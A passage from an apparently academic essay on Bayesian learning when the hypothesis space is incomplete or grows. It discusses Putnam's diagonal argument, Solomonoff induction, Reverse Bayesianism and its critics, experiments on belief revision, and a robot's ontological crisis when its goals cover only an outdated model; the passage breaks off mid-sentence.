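A year before Solomonoff published his proposal, the philosopher Hilary Putnam had argued that no machine could do what it seemed to promise. His target was Rudolf Carnap's attempt to define the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, gives a simplified version of the argument, which concerns two conditions on a method of prediction:

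- If the sequence follows any computable pattern, the method eventually gives the correct next symbol a probability above 1/2 and keeps doing so.
- The method is itself computable.

Suppose some method meets the second condition. We can use it to construct a sequence as follows:

1. Run the method to find the probability it gives to a 1 as the first symbol.
2. If that probability is above 1/2, write a 0. Otherwise, write a 1.
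3. Give the method the symbols written so far and find the probability it gives to a 1 as the next symbol.
4. Choose the next symbol by the same rule, and continue in this way forever.

Every step of this recipe is computable, so the recipe is a program and the sequence follows a computable pattern. But the method never gives the correct next symbol a probability above 1/2, so it fails the first condition.

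After k ones in n symbols, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (k + 1) / (n + 2) that the next symbol is a 1.

| Symbol | Probability the rule gives to a 1 | Symbol written |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1 |
| Second | 2/3 | 0 |
| Third | 1/2 | 1 |
| Fourth | 3/5 | 0 |
| Fifth | 1/2 | 1 |
| Sixth | 4/7 | 0 |

The sequence that defeats Laplace's rule is 101010 and so on, which is easy to continue. A method that looks for alternation would do better, but the same recipe would produce a more complicated sequence that defeats it.

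The method loses at least one bit on every symbol of such a sequence, so its total loss grows without limit, while the program that generates the sequence loses nothing. The total loss of Solomonoff's mixture can exceed that of any program on its list by only a bounded amount, so the mixture over all computable predictors is not itself computable.

Sterkenburg distinguishes two senses in which the mixture might be called universal. The first is that it succeeds in every computable world. This is true, but it helps only if our world is computable, which is hard to establish. The second is that it does as well as any method we could use. This assumes nothing about the world, and it seems reasonable to say that we can use only computable methods. But the mixture is not computable, so by that standard we could not use it.

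Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's ideas mathematically precise around 1970, partly solved this problem. Some programs stall, running forever without producing another symbol, and no computer can list exactly the programs that never stall. Levin's version includes those that do. The probabilities that the next symbol is 0 or 1 may then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the output stops. A computer still cannot calculate the mixture's probability for a sequence exactly, but it can approximate it from below with estimates that never decrease. The mixture now belongs to the class it mixes, so Putnam's construction does not rule it out.

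To predict the next symbol, however, an agent needs its probability given the earlier ones, which is a ratio of two such numbers. As the estimates of both numbers rise, their ratio can go up or down. Sterkenburg proves by another diagonal argument that a computer cannot approximate these predictions from below. If it could, a program could write 1s until the rising estimates put the mixture's probability of another 1 above 1/2, which must happen eventually because the mixture learns the pattern of repeated 1s. The program could then write a 0, go back to writing 1s until the same thing happens, and repeat. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet the mixture would give the correct symbol a probability below 1/2 infinitely often, which contradicts its ability to learn every computable sequence.

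At best, a computer can produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right prediction, but we could never tell from the guesses that they had settled. If we counted such methods as usable, Putnam's original argument would apply to them too, and Sterkenburg shows that it also applies at every higher level of the standard hierarchy of uncomputable functions.

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) describes a similar conflict for agents that assign probabilities to sentences. Putnam wanted a language rich enough for all of empirical science, so the language has to include at least arithmetic. In an influential framework from 1982, every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0. If a formula of arithmetic could define these probabilities, it would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved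 impossible. The probabilities are therefore far beyond what a computer can calculate. The paper also tries a weaker framework, based on what can be proved instead of what is true. Formulas can define some of its priors, but computers still cannot calculate them.

An engineer could try to avoid these problems by limiting the length of the programs and the time they may run. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, objects that no computable approximation behaves like Solomonoff's method in the long run. Sterkenburg adds that any computable method counts as an approximation to it, given a suitable choice of universal machine and limits. He therefore thinks the advice to approximate it amounts to little more than telling people to consider as many hypotheses as they can.

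Putnam's argument shows that for every computable agent there is a computable world it fails to predict, but not that the agent will ever encounter that world. A robot could operate only in corridors that its program predicts well. The more important consequence for the robot is that no machine can carry out the calculation that would have made every discovery an ordinary update.

### Good predictions from false programs

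Even an agent with unlimited computing power would have reason to care whether the true program was on its list. The assumption that the true hypothesis has positive prior probability is called realizability. The loss bound doesn't require it, but Demski and Garrabrant list several things that can go wrong when it fails. The agent's probabilities may swing back and forth forever, as they did for the agent with two wrong hypotheses about a fair coin. They may also be badly calibrated, so that events to which the agent gives 90 per cent probability happen much less often than that. Its estimates of averages, hidden variables and causes may be wrong too.

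A predictor can have a small loss and still estimate an average very badly. Suppose a machine pays £1 every time, but a predictor always assigns probability 0.001 to a payment of £1 million and 0.999 to £1. Each payment adds only about 0.0014 bits to its loss, so it could repeat this prediction about 69,000 times before its total loss reached 100 bits. Its expected payment would still be about £1,001. Replacing the £1 million with £1 billion would make the error in that estimate a thousand times larger without adding to the loss.

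Hidden variables are a problem because the loss depends only on the readings, so a program can predict the readings well while being wrong about how the world produces them. When the four-cell robot stood in the fourth of five cells, it was 99 per cent sure that it was in cell 3, and its next reading was the one it expected. A robot whose goal is to stand in a particular cell can therefore predict its readings correctly and still stand in the wrong cell.

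The bound also covers only the observations the agent receives. If pushing left three times at the left end opens a door to a charging room, a robot that never does so can keep believing a program without the door. It will miss the charging room, but the mistaken belief will cause no errors in predicting what it does observe.

So a guarantee about AIXI's predictions does not extend to its actions. Demski and Garrabrant mention two results about how well AIXI acts, and both assume realizability. The first is that AIXI gets the highest expected reward if the environment is a random draw from its prior, which is almost true by definition. The second is that a modified agent eventually does well in any environment that behaves like a program with access to random numbers. This agent sometimes picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts as if it were true.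 Demski and Garrabrant write that we do not know whether AIXI performs well without realizability.

Game theorists call the same assumption a grain of truth. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains that a Bayesian player in an infinite game learns to predict the other players if its prior gives some probability to their actual strategies. Such a prior is hard to construct when the others are reasoning about the player in the same way.

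### Hypotheses that nobody has constructed yet

Putnam thought that scientists could escape his argument by relying on the hypotheses that people actually propose. His method always accepts the earliest proposal that fits all the data so far. If somebody proposes the true computable hypothesis, the method will eventually accept it and stick to it. Sterkenburg replies that this gives scientists no advantage over Bayesians, who can also learn any true hypothesis on their list. No computer can generate a list of all the computable hypotheses and nothing else, so both methods depend on where their hypotheses come from.

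Cognitive scientists ask a similar question about how children learn. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that one can't acquire a new concept by testing hypotheses, because one must already have the concept to state the hypothesis. A child who tests whether an object is a carburettor must already be able to think about carburettors. Fodor concluded that all concepts are innate except those we can build from others, and he thought few everyday concepts could be built this way.

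Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, distinguishes two hypothesis spaces. The latent space contains everything that a learner could represent. The explicit space contains the hypotheses that the learner has constructed, which are the only ones it can compare, test and use. Perfors compares the learner to an English typewriter with an endless supply of paper, which can produce *The Tempest* but not a Vermeer or a poem in Russian. Its latent space is every document it could type, and its explicit space is the pages typed so far.

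On this account, a learner first generates a hypothesis, moving it from the latent space into the explicit one, and then tests it against others already in the explicit space. Fodor is right that a learner can only test a hypothesis they already have, but that hypothesis did not have to be in the explicit space before they generated it. Perfors calls Fodor's conclusion true but trivial if "having a concept" only means being able to represent it.

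Perfors also argues that the latent space itself can never grow through learning. Any explanation of how a learner adds hypotheses to it must describe a process, and everything that process could add was already part of a larger latent space. If no such explanation is possible, the additions are random, and there is nothing for a science of learning to study. Swapping an English keyboard for a Cyrillic one makes new documents possible, but both keyboards belong to a wider space of machines that produce documents.

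This shows that an observer who understands the whole process can always describe a fixed space, but not that the space belongs to the learner. When a programmer adds a fifth cell to the robot's model, the process that explains the addition includes the programmer. The larger space is then latent in the robot and the programmer together, and the robot could not have searched it alone.

### Whether searching is conditioning

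Now suppose the robot can write models for itself. Its latent space includes every corridor, but so far it has constructed only the four-cell program. After the surprising crossing, it changes a 4 to a 5 and gives the new program a quarter of the old one's weight. It then calculates the probability of the crossing under each program and gets odds of about 8 to 1 for five cells. These are the same odds it would have reached by considering both programs from the start.

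The robot reaches the same answer that conditioning would have given, but it does not get there by conditioning. Before the search, it made all its predictions with one program, which had a probability of 1 among the programs it was using. After the search, that program has a probability of about 0.11, and conditioning cannot lower a probability of 1.

The prior and the evidence also do not determine which program the robot writes next. It might have kept the four cells and raised the failure rate from 1 per cent to 25 per cent. With the same two-bit penalty, one crossing would have favoured that program over the original by about 2.7 to 1. A robot that stopped searching there would have improved its predictions without finding the fifth cell, although the five-cell program makes the crossing three times as probable as the revised four-cell program does. An agent that conditioned on the whole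 space would have compared all three programs at once.

The search also requires a record of past readings. A robot can forget its old readings if it keeps the same model, but without them it can't score a new five-cell program on the old evidence, even though it can construct one. Its probabilities for four cells don't contain enough information to work out how well the five-cell program would have predicted the past.

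Some searches come close to conditioning. Perfors notes that when a hypothesis space is too large to check in full, modellers sample hypotheses from it using methods guaranteed to converge eventually on the correct probabilities. If the robot's latent space contained only straight corridors of up to 100 cells, the robot could try them all, and it would be fair to call the result slow conditioning. But when the latent space contains every program, no computer can work out the full mixture's predictions and know how accurate they are, as the diagonal arguments show. At any time, a bounded agent has probabilities only for the programs it has constructed, and it needs some rule other than conditioning for when to search, where to look and when to stop. Demski and Garrabrant similarly expect an agent smaller than its world to make updates that do not fit the standard Bayesian framework.

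### What the programs have in common

A program can be in the mixture if it takes the robot's moves as input and assigns probabilities to the robot's readings. The programs share this alphabet of actions and observations, which de Blanc also keeps fixed across his models, but they can differ in everything else. One program may represent the robot as a point that moves through five fixed cells. A second may keep the robot still and slide the corridor past it. A third may store only the number of steps left before the right-hand wall. If all three assign the same probabilities to the same readings, no evidence will change the odds between them.

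Solomonoff wanted to predict future events directly from past data, without explicitly formulating scientific laws. His mixture can assign a probability close to 1 to the next reading being "right end" even though its programs represent the corridor differently. But "the robot is in cell 4" describes the internal states of one program, and the mixture has no general rule for finding the equivalent statement about the others.

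An agent such as AIXI avoids the difficulty because its goal concerns a reward that it receives as an observation. For agents with other goals, de Blanc suggests that a programmer could specify a family of ontologies and have the utility function translated into each of them before switching the agent on. This is feasible for corridors that differ only in length. If the list included every program, however, the translation would have to find the right-hand end of the corridor in the memory of programs that nobody has written out. Until that is done, the robot can give the five-cell program a probability of 89 per cent and still have no utility for any of its five cells.

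## When to leave an old space and what beliefs to carry over

A robot that can write its own models still has to decide when to distrust its current model and, once it adopts a new one, how much of its old beliefs to keep. Conditioning doesn't determine either, so economists, statisticians and philosophers have proposed rules for each.

### A threshold for surprise

The economist Pietro Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, describes an agent that conditions on ordinary news but reconsiders its prior after news that it thought very unlikely. The agent has a threshold ε, such as 5 per cent, and a second-order prior ρ, which gives a weight to each prior π that it might adopt. It starts with the prior that has the greatest weight. When it learns A, it follows two steps:

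1. If its current prior gave A a probability above ε, it conditions on A as usual.
2. Otherwise, it selects the prior π\* that maximises ρ(π) · π(A), and then conditions π\* on A.

The first factor favours priors that seemed plausible beforehand, and the second favours those that made the news likely.

Suppose the robot has three models on its list, each with a 1 per cent chance that a move fails. It starts at the left end and reads "neither" after three moves right, then "right end" after a fourth. It treats this crossing as a single piece of evidence.

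| Model | Weight ρ | Probability of the crossing | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four cells | 0.90 | 0.029 | 0.026 |
| Five cells | 0.08 | 0.961 | 0.077 |
| Six cells | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The robot reconsiders its four-cell model because that model gave the crossing a probability below 5 per cent. It switches to the five-cell model, which has the largest product, and uses only that model. An ordinary Bayesian with the same three weights would be 75 per cent confident of five cells and 25 per cent confident of four.

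An agent can reconsider and still keep its old model. If the weights had been 0.99 for four cells and 0.01 for five, the products would have been about 0.029 and 0.010, and the robot would have selected the four-cell model again. With a threshold of zero, the agent reconsiders only after news to which it had given zero probability, much like an agent with a conditional probability system.

The outcome also depends on how the agent groups the evidence. If the threshold is 1 per cent and the robot tests each crossing separately, it will never reconsider, because every crossing has a probability of 2.9 per cent. Two crossings together have a probability of less than 0.1 per cent, which is low enough to trigger the second step. The opposite problem arises with a fair coin. Every exact sequence of ten tosses has a probability of 1/1,024, so an agent with the same threshold would reconsider after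 any ten tosses, even though nothing odd had happened.

All the priors in Ortoleva's model are defined over the same state space, and each needs a weight before the surprising event. The robot can use his rule to switch from one listed model to another, but not to find a model that nobody has listed.

### Checking a model without a rival

In *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argue that good statisticians already use Bayesian updating within a model to estimate its unknown quantities, then check whether the fitted model could plausibly have produced the data. Gelman and Shalizi regard this check as closer to deriving a theory's predictions and trying to refute them than to raising or lowering the theory's probability.

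In a posterior predictive check, the statistician uses the fitted model to simulate many imaginary data sets and compares them with the real one. The comparison concerns some chosen feature of the data, T. If y is the real data and y_rep a simulated copy, the statistician calculates

p = P(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y).

A value close to 0 or 1 means that the model would rarely produce data like the real data in that respect.

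The robot learned from a long run of four-move crossings that its motors fail a quarter of the time. This fitted model predicts that about eight of the latest 20 crossings would take only three moves, but none did. If the model were true, the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 57,000. The programmer can discover this mismatch without having thought of a five-cell corridor, whereas Ortoleva's agent compares models only with others on its list.

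Choosing the average number of moves as T would have missed the problem, because a crossing of a four-cell corridor with that failure rate takes four moves on average, exactly the average the robot has observed. The programmer therefore has to judge which features matter and how large a misfit to tolerate. Gelman and Shalizi assume from the start that a statistical model is false in some respects and use checks to find out which errors are serious, so they do not automatically reject a model that fails a check. The missing three-move crossings might make an engineer suspect a longer corridor, but the engineer would still have to write the new model.

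### Keeping the old ratios

Once a new possibility is on the list, the agent must make room for it. Under Reverse Bayesianism, which Karni and Vierø proposed in 2013, it does so without changing the ratios between old probabilities. Write P for the probabilities before the change and P⁺ for those after it. For any two incompatible old possibilities A and B with positive probability,

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

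Suppose you think tonight's film is a thriller with probability 0.6 or a comedy with probability 0.4. You then realise that it could be a drama and give that a probability of 0.2. The rule has you split the remaining 0.8 between the thriller and the comedy in their old ratio of 3 to 2, so the thriller gets 0.8 · 0.6 = 0.48 and the comedy gets 0.8 · 0.4 = 0.32. If you later rule out a drama, conditioning takes you back to 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4. Adding the drama is an ordinary update in reverse, which is how the rule got its name.

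The 0.2 did not come from the rule. Each row below the first satisfies it equally well:

| | Drama | Thriller | Comedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | not considered | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| After, small share | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| After, moderate share | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| After, large share | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory does not predict the probability of new events, but they reply that ordinary Bayesianism does not supply the prior either. In Savage's theory, an observer infers a person's prior from the person's choices among acts. An observer could infer the new probabilities in the same way, from choices made after the discovery. This is a fair reply for an economist who wants to describe someone's beliefs, but it is less useful to the person at the cinema who wants to know how seriously to take dramas.

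Their main argument for the rule is about choices between bets. If two bets have the same payoff in every newly discovered state, Karni and Vierø's consistency axiom requires you to rank them as you did before the discovery, since the new states give you no reason to favour either. Suppose you value money in proportion to its amount. You were originally indifferent between a bet that pays £10 if the film is a thriller and one that pays £15 if it is a comedy, because 0.6 · 10 = 0.4 · 15. Both bets pay nothing if it is a drama, so by the axiom you should still be indifferent. That means 10 · P⁺(thriller) = 15 · P⁺(comedy), so the ratio of the two probabilities must still be 3 to 2.

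Philosophers who support the rule usually argue instead that an agent should change its beliefs no more than it has to. Steele and Stefánsson report that Richard Bradley derives the rule from the rigidity of conditional probabilities. This means your probability for a thriller, given that the film is one of the genres you had in mind, should be the same as before.

For a refinement, the rule applies to each old state and the set of finer states that replaces it. Together, these sets cover every possibility, so keeping the ratios between their probabilities also keeps every old probability the same. If you split thrillers into easy and difficult ones, their combined probability stays at 0.6.

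### Filling in the missing numbers

*Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) adds an assumption, act independence, that reduces how much the agent must decide separately. The paper uses Karni and Vierø's states, each of which specifies the consequence of every available act. Act independence means that the result of one act carries no information about the result of another.

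Suppose you can play either of two gambling machines, and you think each pays nothing or £1. You give the left machine a 0.3 chance of paying and the right machine a 0.5 chance, independently. You then discover that either can pay £10. That adds five states to the original four. Reverse Bayesianism fixes the ratios among the four old states but not how to divide probability among the five new ones. If you learn that the left machine pays £10 with probability 0.1 and the right one with probability 0.2, act independence settles everything:

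| | Right pays nothing | Right pays £1 | Right pays £10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left pays nothing | 0.252 | 0.252 | 0.126 |
| Left pays £1 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.054 |
| Left pays £10 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.020 |

Each old state keeps 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.72 of its probability, and the new states get the remaining 0.28. This calculation requires the values 0.1 and 0.2, which Chakravarty and colleagues assume the discovery reveals.

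Assuming independence is also not always reasonable. Whether fracking for gas contaminates groundwater probably has little to do with whether a shipment of liquefied gas explodes. But the risk of catching HIV from a shared needle is related to the risk of catching it from unprotected sex, because both depend on how common the virus is. In such cases, the agent must also know how the results are correlated. If the two machines each paid the £10 prize with probability 0.1 and always paid it together, the chance of a double prize would be 0.1, compared with 0.01 if they were independent.

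Another extension allows a discovery to both add new states and rule out old ones. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism: A Generalization*, describe an injured athlete considering a painkiller. Without it, he is sure to compete next year but not next month. With it, he gives himself an even chance of being ready next month, and otherwise expects to be ready next year. He then discovers that the drug is highly addictive, so taking it would mean time in rehabilitation and might end his career. The discovery adds the consequence "never competes again" and removes the state in which the drug gets him ready next month.

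The revised rule preserves probability ratios only among states that the agent thought possible before and still thinks possible now. For the athlete, the only such state is the one in which he competes next year whether or not he takes the drug. This leaves no ratio to preserve, so the rule does not constrain his new beliefs. It does constrain beliefs when more than one state remains possible. If you gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to a thriller, a comedy and a western, then learned of dramas and ruled out westerns at the same time, your new probabilities for the thriller and the comedy would still have to be in the ratio of 5 to 3.

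One could instead divide the athlete's discovery into two stages, first adding the new state and then conditioning on the loss of the old one. His final beliefs can be the same, but if he has to decide after the first stage and before the second, he may take the drug because he still thinks it could get him ready next month. After the second stage, taking it cannot make him better off and may make him worse off.

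### Where the ratios seem to change

Steele and Stefánsson accept that Reverse Bayesianism may hold in Karni and Vierø's restricted setting, but they argue that it is not a general requirement of rationality. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Someone then points out that they might be planning a surprise party for you, which had not occurred to you. You now think an affair is less likely, relative to their being warm friends, than you did before.

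Some invented numbers show why the ratio changes. Suppose that, before seeing the visit, you gave an affair a probability of 0.05 and friendship 0.95. You thought such a visit was 50 per cent likely if they were having an affair and 1 per cent likely if they were friends. After the visit, the odds of an affair against friendship are 0.05 · 0.5 to 0.95 · 0.01, so you are 72 per cent sure of an affair. Then the idea of a party makes you raise the probability of a secret visit between friends from 1 to 10 per cent. Recalculating lowers the probability of an affair to 21 per cent. You have seen nothing new, but friendship now explains the visit much better.

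In another example, you start with a probability of 0.5 each for thriller and comedy, then refine your possibilities by realising that films differ in how difficult their language is. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so you give easy language a probability of 0.9. You also think that 80 per cent of easy films and 20 per cent of difficult ones are thrillers. Your probability for a thriller should then be 0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.74, which raises the ratio of thriller to comedy from 1 to almost 3.

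A defender of the rule could object that you already knew about the owner, so you should have favoured thrillers from the start. Steele and Stefánsson reply that you could not connect the owner's character with the genre until you had thought of language difficulty.

Steele and Stefánsson's third example, special relativity, isolates the effect of awareness less well than the other two. Nineteenth-century physicists had opinions about whether the measured speed of light would depend on the observer's motion, and those opinions changed after Einstein. But Steele and Stefánsson describe physicists as first becoming aware of the theory and then accepting it, and evidence could account for much of the change that came with acceptance.

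Mahtani's objection uses the example of the singer in the shower. You think the landlord and Bob are equally likely to be singing. Since you believe Bob is the only tenant, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" each have a probability of 0.5. You then realise there may be another tenant. If the ratio of these probabilities has to stay at 1, the probability that the other tenant is singing must be zero.

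Applying the rule only to incompatible propositions does not help. "Landlord" and "a tenant" are incompatible and cover all the cases, so they must keep their probabilities of 0.5 each. "Landlord" and "Bob" are also incompatible, so "Bob" must also get 0.5, which again leaves nothing for the other tenant.

### Attempts to repair the rule

Steele and Stefánsson suggest keeping the rule only when the growth in awareness is evidentially irrelevant to the two propositions. In the version Mahtani examines, the growth is irrelevant if both propositions are incompatible with the new possibilities, or if assuming that one of the new possibilities is true would leave the original ratio between the two propositions unchanged.

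This works for the singer. "Landlord" and "Bob" are both incompatible with another tenant's singing, so their probabilities must stay equal. "Landlord" and "a tenant" don't meet either condition, so their ratio may change. You could give 0.4 to the landlord, 0.4 to Bob and 0.2 to the other tenant. This raises the total for tenants to 0.6, which seems reasonable because you now think there may be two of them.

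But Mahtani gives a second example with the same structure. Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe the tails side always shows a lion. You give "heads", "tails" and "lion" a probability of 0.5 each. You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge on the tails side. "Heads" and "lion" are both incompatible with "Stonehenge", so by the restricted rule they must stay equal. If you give "Stonehenge" 0.2, "heads" and "lion" get 0.4 each, but "heads" should still be 0.5 because you know the coin is fair.

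| Old possibility | Another old possibility | New possibility | Ratio that should stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord, 0.4 | Bob, 0.4 | Other tenant, 0.2 | Landlord to Bob |
| Heads, 0.5 | Lion, 0.3 | Stonehenge, 0.2 | Heads to tails |

The two cases have the same logical form and the same starting probabilities, so Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction is likely to give the right answer in both. An agent also needs to know something about flats and coins.

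Her own explanation is that people often have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. If the singer shouts, "Bob and I are your tenants" on your first visit to what looks like communal housing, you may be only mildly surprised. If you have often stayed there and know it as the small home of two close friends, you will be astonished. You had not thought about another tenant in either case, so Mahtani attributes the difference to your earlier dispositions. If those dispositions count as probabilities, you may have had an opinion about the other tenant all along, and conditioning could explain your response to new evidence.

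That would reclassify many ordinary cases of awareness growth, but Mahtani does not try to extend the account to radically new concepts. The account is also hard to apply to the robot. A person who has forgotten about a possible tenant still knows what tenants are, but the robot's four-cell program provides no basis for treating a fifth cell as more or less likely than a side passage.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani's cases by separating two tasks. In awareness revision, the agent works out which propositions in its new state of awareness correspond to which old ones. In belief extension, it assigns probabilities to the propositions in that new state. Roussos argues that one can define a rule such as Reverse Bayesianism only after the first task, and reformulates Reverse Bayesianism to take the correspondence as an input.

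One way to apply this idea is to match the old possibility "Bob, the only tenant" with the new possibility "Bob", and the old possibility "tails, showing a lion" with the new possibility "tails". Keeping the ratios between matched possibilities then gives sensible answers in both cases, but those answers depend mostly on the choice of matches. Roussos proposes that agents should choose matches conservatively, keeping earlier reasoning about the structure of their awareness where nothing has disturbed it, but presents this as only a partial answer. The robot faces the same difficulty. On de Blanc's map from five cells to four, neither of the old middle cells has an exact counterpart, so there is no ratio between them to carry over until someone chooses how to match them.

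Steele and Stefánsson consider a more basic principle than fixed ratios, which they call Awareness Rigidity. The idea is to keep your old opinions on the assumption that the truth lies within what you had previously considered. In the party example, if you assume that nobody is planning a party, your probability for an affair should still be 72 per cent. More formally, let T\* be the narrowest proposition on the new list that you used to regard as certain. Then

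P⁺(A | T\*) = P(A).

When you first think of dramas, T\* is "thriller or comedy". But in a refinement, the old possibilities still cover everything, so T\* is certain and the principle requires every old probability to stay the same. The thriller's probability would then stay at 0.5 after you thought about difficult language, although 0.74 seemed reasonable. Steele and Stefánsson therefore reject the principle for refinements and leave open whether it holds for expansions.

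Defenders of fixed ratios could say that these examples combine two changes. First you become aware of the party and keep the old ratios, and then you reconsider how likely an affair is. Steele and Stefánsson object that only the growth in awareness prompts the second change. Schipper notes that when no time passes, economists treat fixed ratios as a consistency condition that lets them study differences in awareness separately from differences in information. That is a reasonable way to set up a comparison, but it does not show that a person who has just thought of the party should keep the old odds.

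### When an old prior loses its authority

Pettigrew rejects the rule even when it is limited to the most specific possibilities on the old list. In the example of Jan's politics, suppose you gave "liberal", "centrist" and "conservative" a probability of 1/3 each because you knew nothing relevant. You then learn that liberals divide into classical liberals and ordoliberals. You still know nothing about how common any of these positions is, so you might give each of the four a probability of 1/4. "Liberal" now has a probability of 1/2, twice that of "conservative", although the two started out equal.

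The example is convincing only if equal division was the right way to set the original probabilities. If your thirds had come from a survey of people like Jan, learning a new name for some of the liberals would be no reason to change those probabilities. Equal division also makes your beliefs depend on how many kinds someone has divided each camp into. With ten kinds of liberal, you would give liberals a probability of 10/12. To refute a universal rule, Pettigrew needs to show only that starting again in this way can be reasonable.

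The reason for the old probability also explains the difference between Mahtani's examples. Heads has a probability of 0.5 because the coin is fair, and a new picture on one side does not affect that. You gave the landlord a probability of 0.5 because you thought only two people could be singing.

Ordinary Bayesian arguments use the prior to judge which new beliefs would be best. Pettigrew argues that the prior can do this only while the agent still sees the world through it. Becoming aware of a new possibility often prompts people to reconsider their prior. They typically realise that if they had known about the possibility at the beginning, they would have started with different probabilities and reached different conclusions from the same evidence. They may then choose a new prior and condition it on everything they have learned. Wenmackers and Romeijn's food inspector did something similar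 when she worked out what her five test results implied about contaminated strips.

Becoming aware of a new possibility usually affects only related beliefs. Learning that Jan could be a leftist might make you reconsider your beliefs about Jan's politics, but not your beliefs about how many white rhinos are left in the wild. But a sceptical hypothesis, such as the idea that the external world is an illusion, could cast doubt on almost everything you believe. Pettigrew offers no rule for when a prior ought to lose its authority. He regards that as a question about what happens to people, and his norms apply only to beliefs that have kept their authority.

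This leaves agents free to change their minds without new evidence, which seems to make their opinions less accurate than they could be. Suppose you give rain tomorrow a probability of 0.4, then change it to 0.6 for no evidential reason. If you measure inaccuracy by the square of the distance from the truth, the total inaccuracy of your two opinions is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Holding 0.5 at both times would have given 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, which is lower in either case. Pettigrew replies that someone who has already held 0.4 can no longer choose 0.5 for both times. They can only stay at 0.4 or move, and neither is certain to be more accurate.

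He concludes that awareness growth constrains our beliefs less often and less strictly than new evidence does. People have usually considered in advance that they might receive a particular piece of evidence, but a new possibility surprises them, which makes them more likely to abandon their prior.

Some philosophers avoid the problem by holding that a body of evidence permits only one set of probabilities. As Pettigrew explains, they don't need a rule for getting from old beliefs to new ones, because the evidence and the current list of possibilities fix the new beliefs directly. On one such view, you should adopt the most evenly spread probabilities that fit the evidence. If you had no evidence about the three film genres, you would give each of them 1/3. This supplies the missing probability for drama but takes no account of what you believed before.

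### What people do with a new urn

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, tested whether people keep the old ratios when something unforeseen happens. In the first of two experiments, participants watched 20 draws from an urn of 60 balls, 24 labelled "80" and 36 labelled "190", but did not know how many there were of each. The labels were prizes in tokens worth 5 cents each, so the balls were worth €4 and €9.50.

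Participants then estimated the probability of each prize and stated the lowest price at which they would sell a chance to draw from the urn. The two probabilities did not have to add up to 100 per cent, so the researchers could interpret any shortfall as belief in a prize that had not yet appeared. The researchers then brought out a second urn, drew a ball from it to reveal a new prize, and added its contents to the first. The new prize was high for some participants and low for others. The researchers had warned only some participants that new prizes might be added.

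The 80s and 190s stayed in the urn, in the ratio of 2 to 3. Someone who had estimated their probabilities correctly at 40 and 60 per cent should have lowered both but kept the ratio. The researchers measured the change in each participant's ratio,

ΔR = (new estimate of A / new estimate of B) − (old estimate of A / old estimate of B).

Reverse Bayesianism predicts that ΔR = 0, and Becker and colleagues found no systematic departure from this. Before the second urn appeared, participants on average gave no probability to unseen prizes, even if they had received the warning. Afterwards, they allowed for further surprises. They also asked a higher price for a chance to draw from the combined urn, even when the new prize was low, though the price rose more when the prize was high.

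In the second experiment, participants drew marbles from an urn without knowing which colours it contained. This time, the researchers asked directly about the chance of "any other possible outcome". Participants again kept the old ratios on the whole, and the researchers argue that participants' beliefs departed less from Reverse Bayesianism than from ordinary Bayesian updating. Participants became less inclined to expect new colours as they drew more marbles, but about a third still expected one after 30 draws.

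These experiments test the rule where it is hardest to dispute. The contents of the old urn remain in the new one, so anyone who uses the available information properly should keep the ratio. The researchers give the example of an urn with 50 black and 50 white marbles, where black and white remain equally likely however many red marbles someone adds. The experiments therefore do not address cases such as the surprise party, in which the new possibility changes how well the old ones explain the evidence.

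A later version of the study, *Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2024), again found no systematic departure from the rule when the new situation contained parts of the old one. It also tested situations where a change of regime was possible, and in these participants eventually replaced their old model with a completely different view of the uncertainty they faced.

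## When a change of ontology breaks an agent's goals

Rules for transferring beliefs to a new hypothesis space don't transfer goals. A robot that follows such a rule may end up with exact probabilities for five cells but a utility function that covers only four. The same can happen to a robot that needed no such rule because its hypotheses included the five-cell model from the start. Whether an agent's hypothesis space has changed therefore doesn't determine whether its utility function still applies.

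| | Utility function still applies | Utility function no longer applies |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis space unchanged | The robot reads "neither" and rules out cells 1 and 4 | The robot has a four-cell and a five-cell model but utilities only for the four-cell one, and becomes 89 per cent sure of five cells |
| Hypothesis space changed | The robot thinks of a slippery floor for the first time, in the same four cells | The robot has only a four-cell model, and constructs a five-cell one |

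The slippery floor was not among the robot's original hypotheses, but its goal still applies because the cells are the same. The robot that starts with both models, by contrast, changes its beliefs only by ordinary conditioning and still ends up in an ontological crisis.

### Utilities with gaps

Suppose again that the robot gives the four-cell program a probability of 0.8 and the five-cell program 0.2, and that one move in a hundred fails in both programs. One crossing changes these probabilities to 0.108 and 0.892. The robot has just read "right end", so it is in cell 4 if the first program is true and in cell 5 if the second is. It can push right against the wall and stay put, or move left.

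Its programmer wrote utilities only for the four-cell program. Let v be the missing utility of the last cell in the five-cell program and w that of the cell before it. Then

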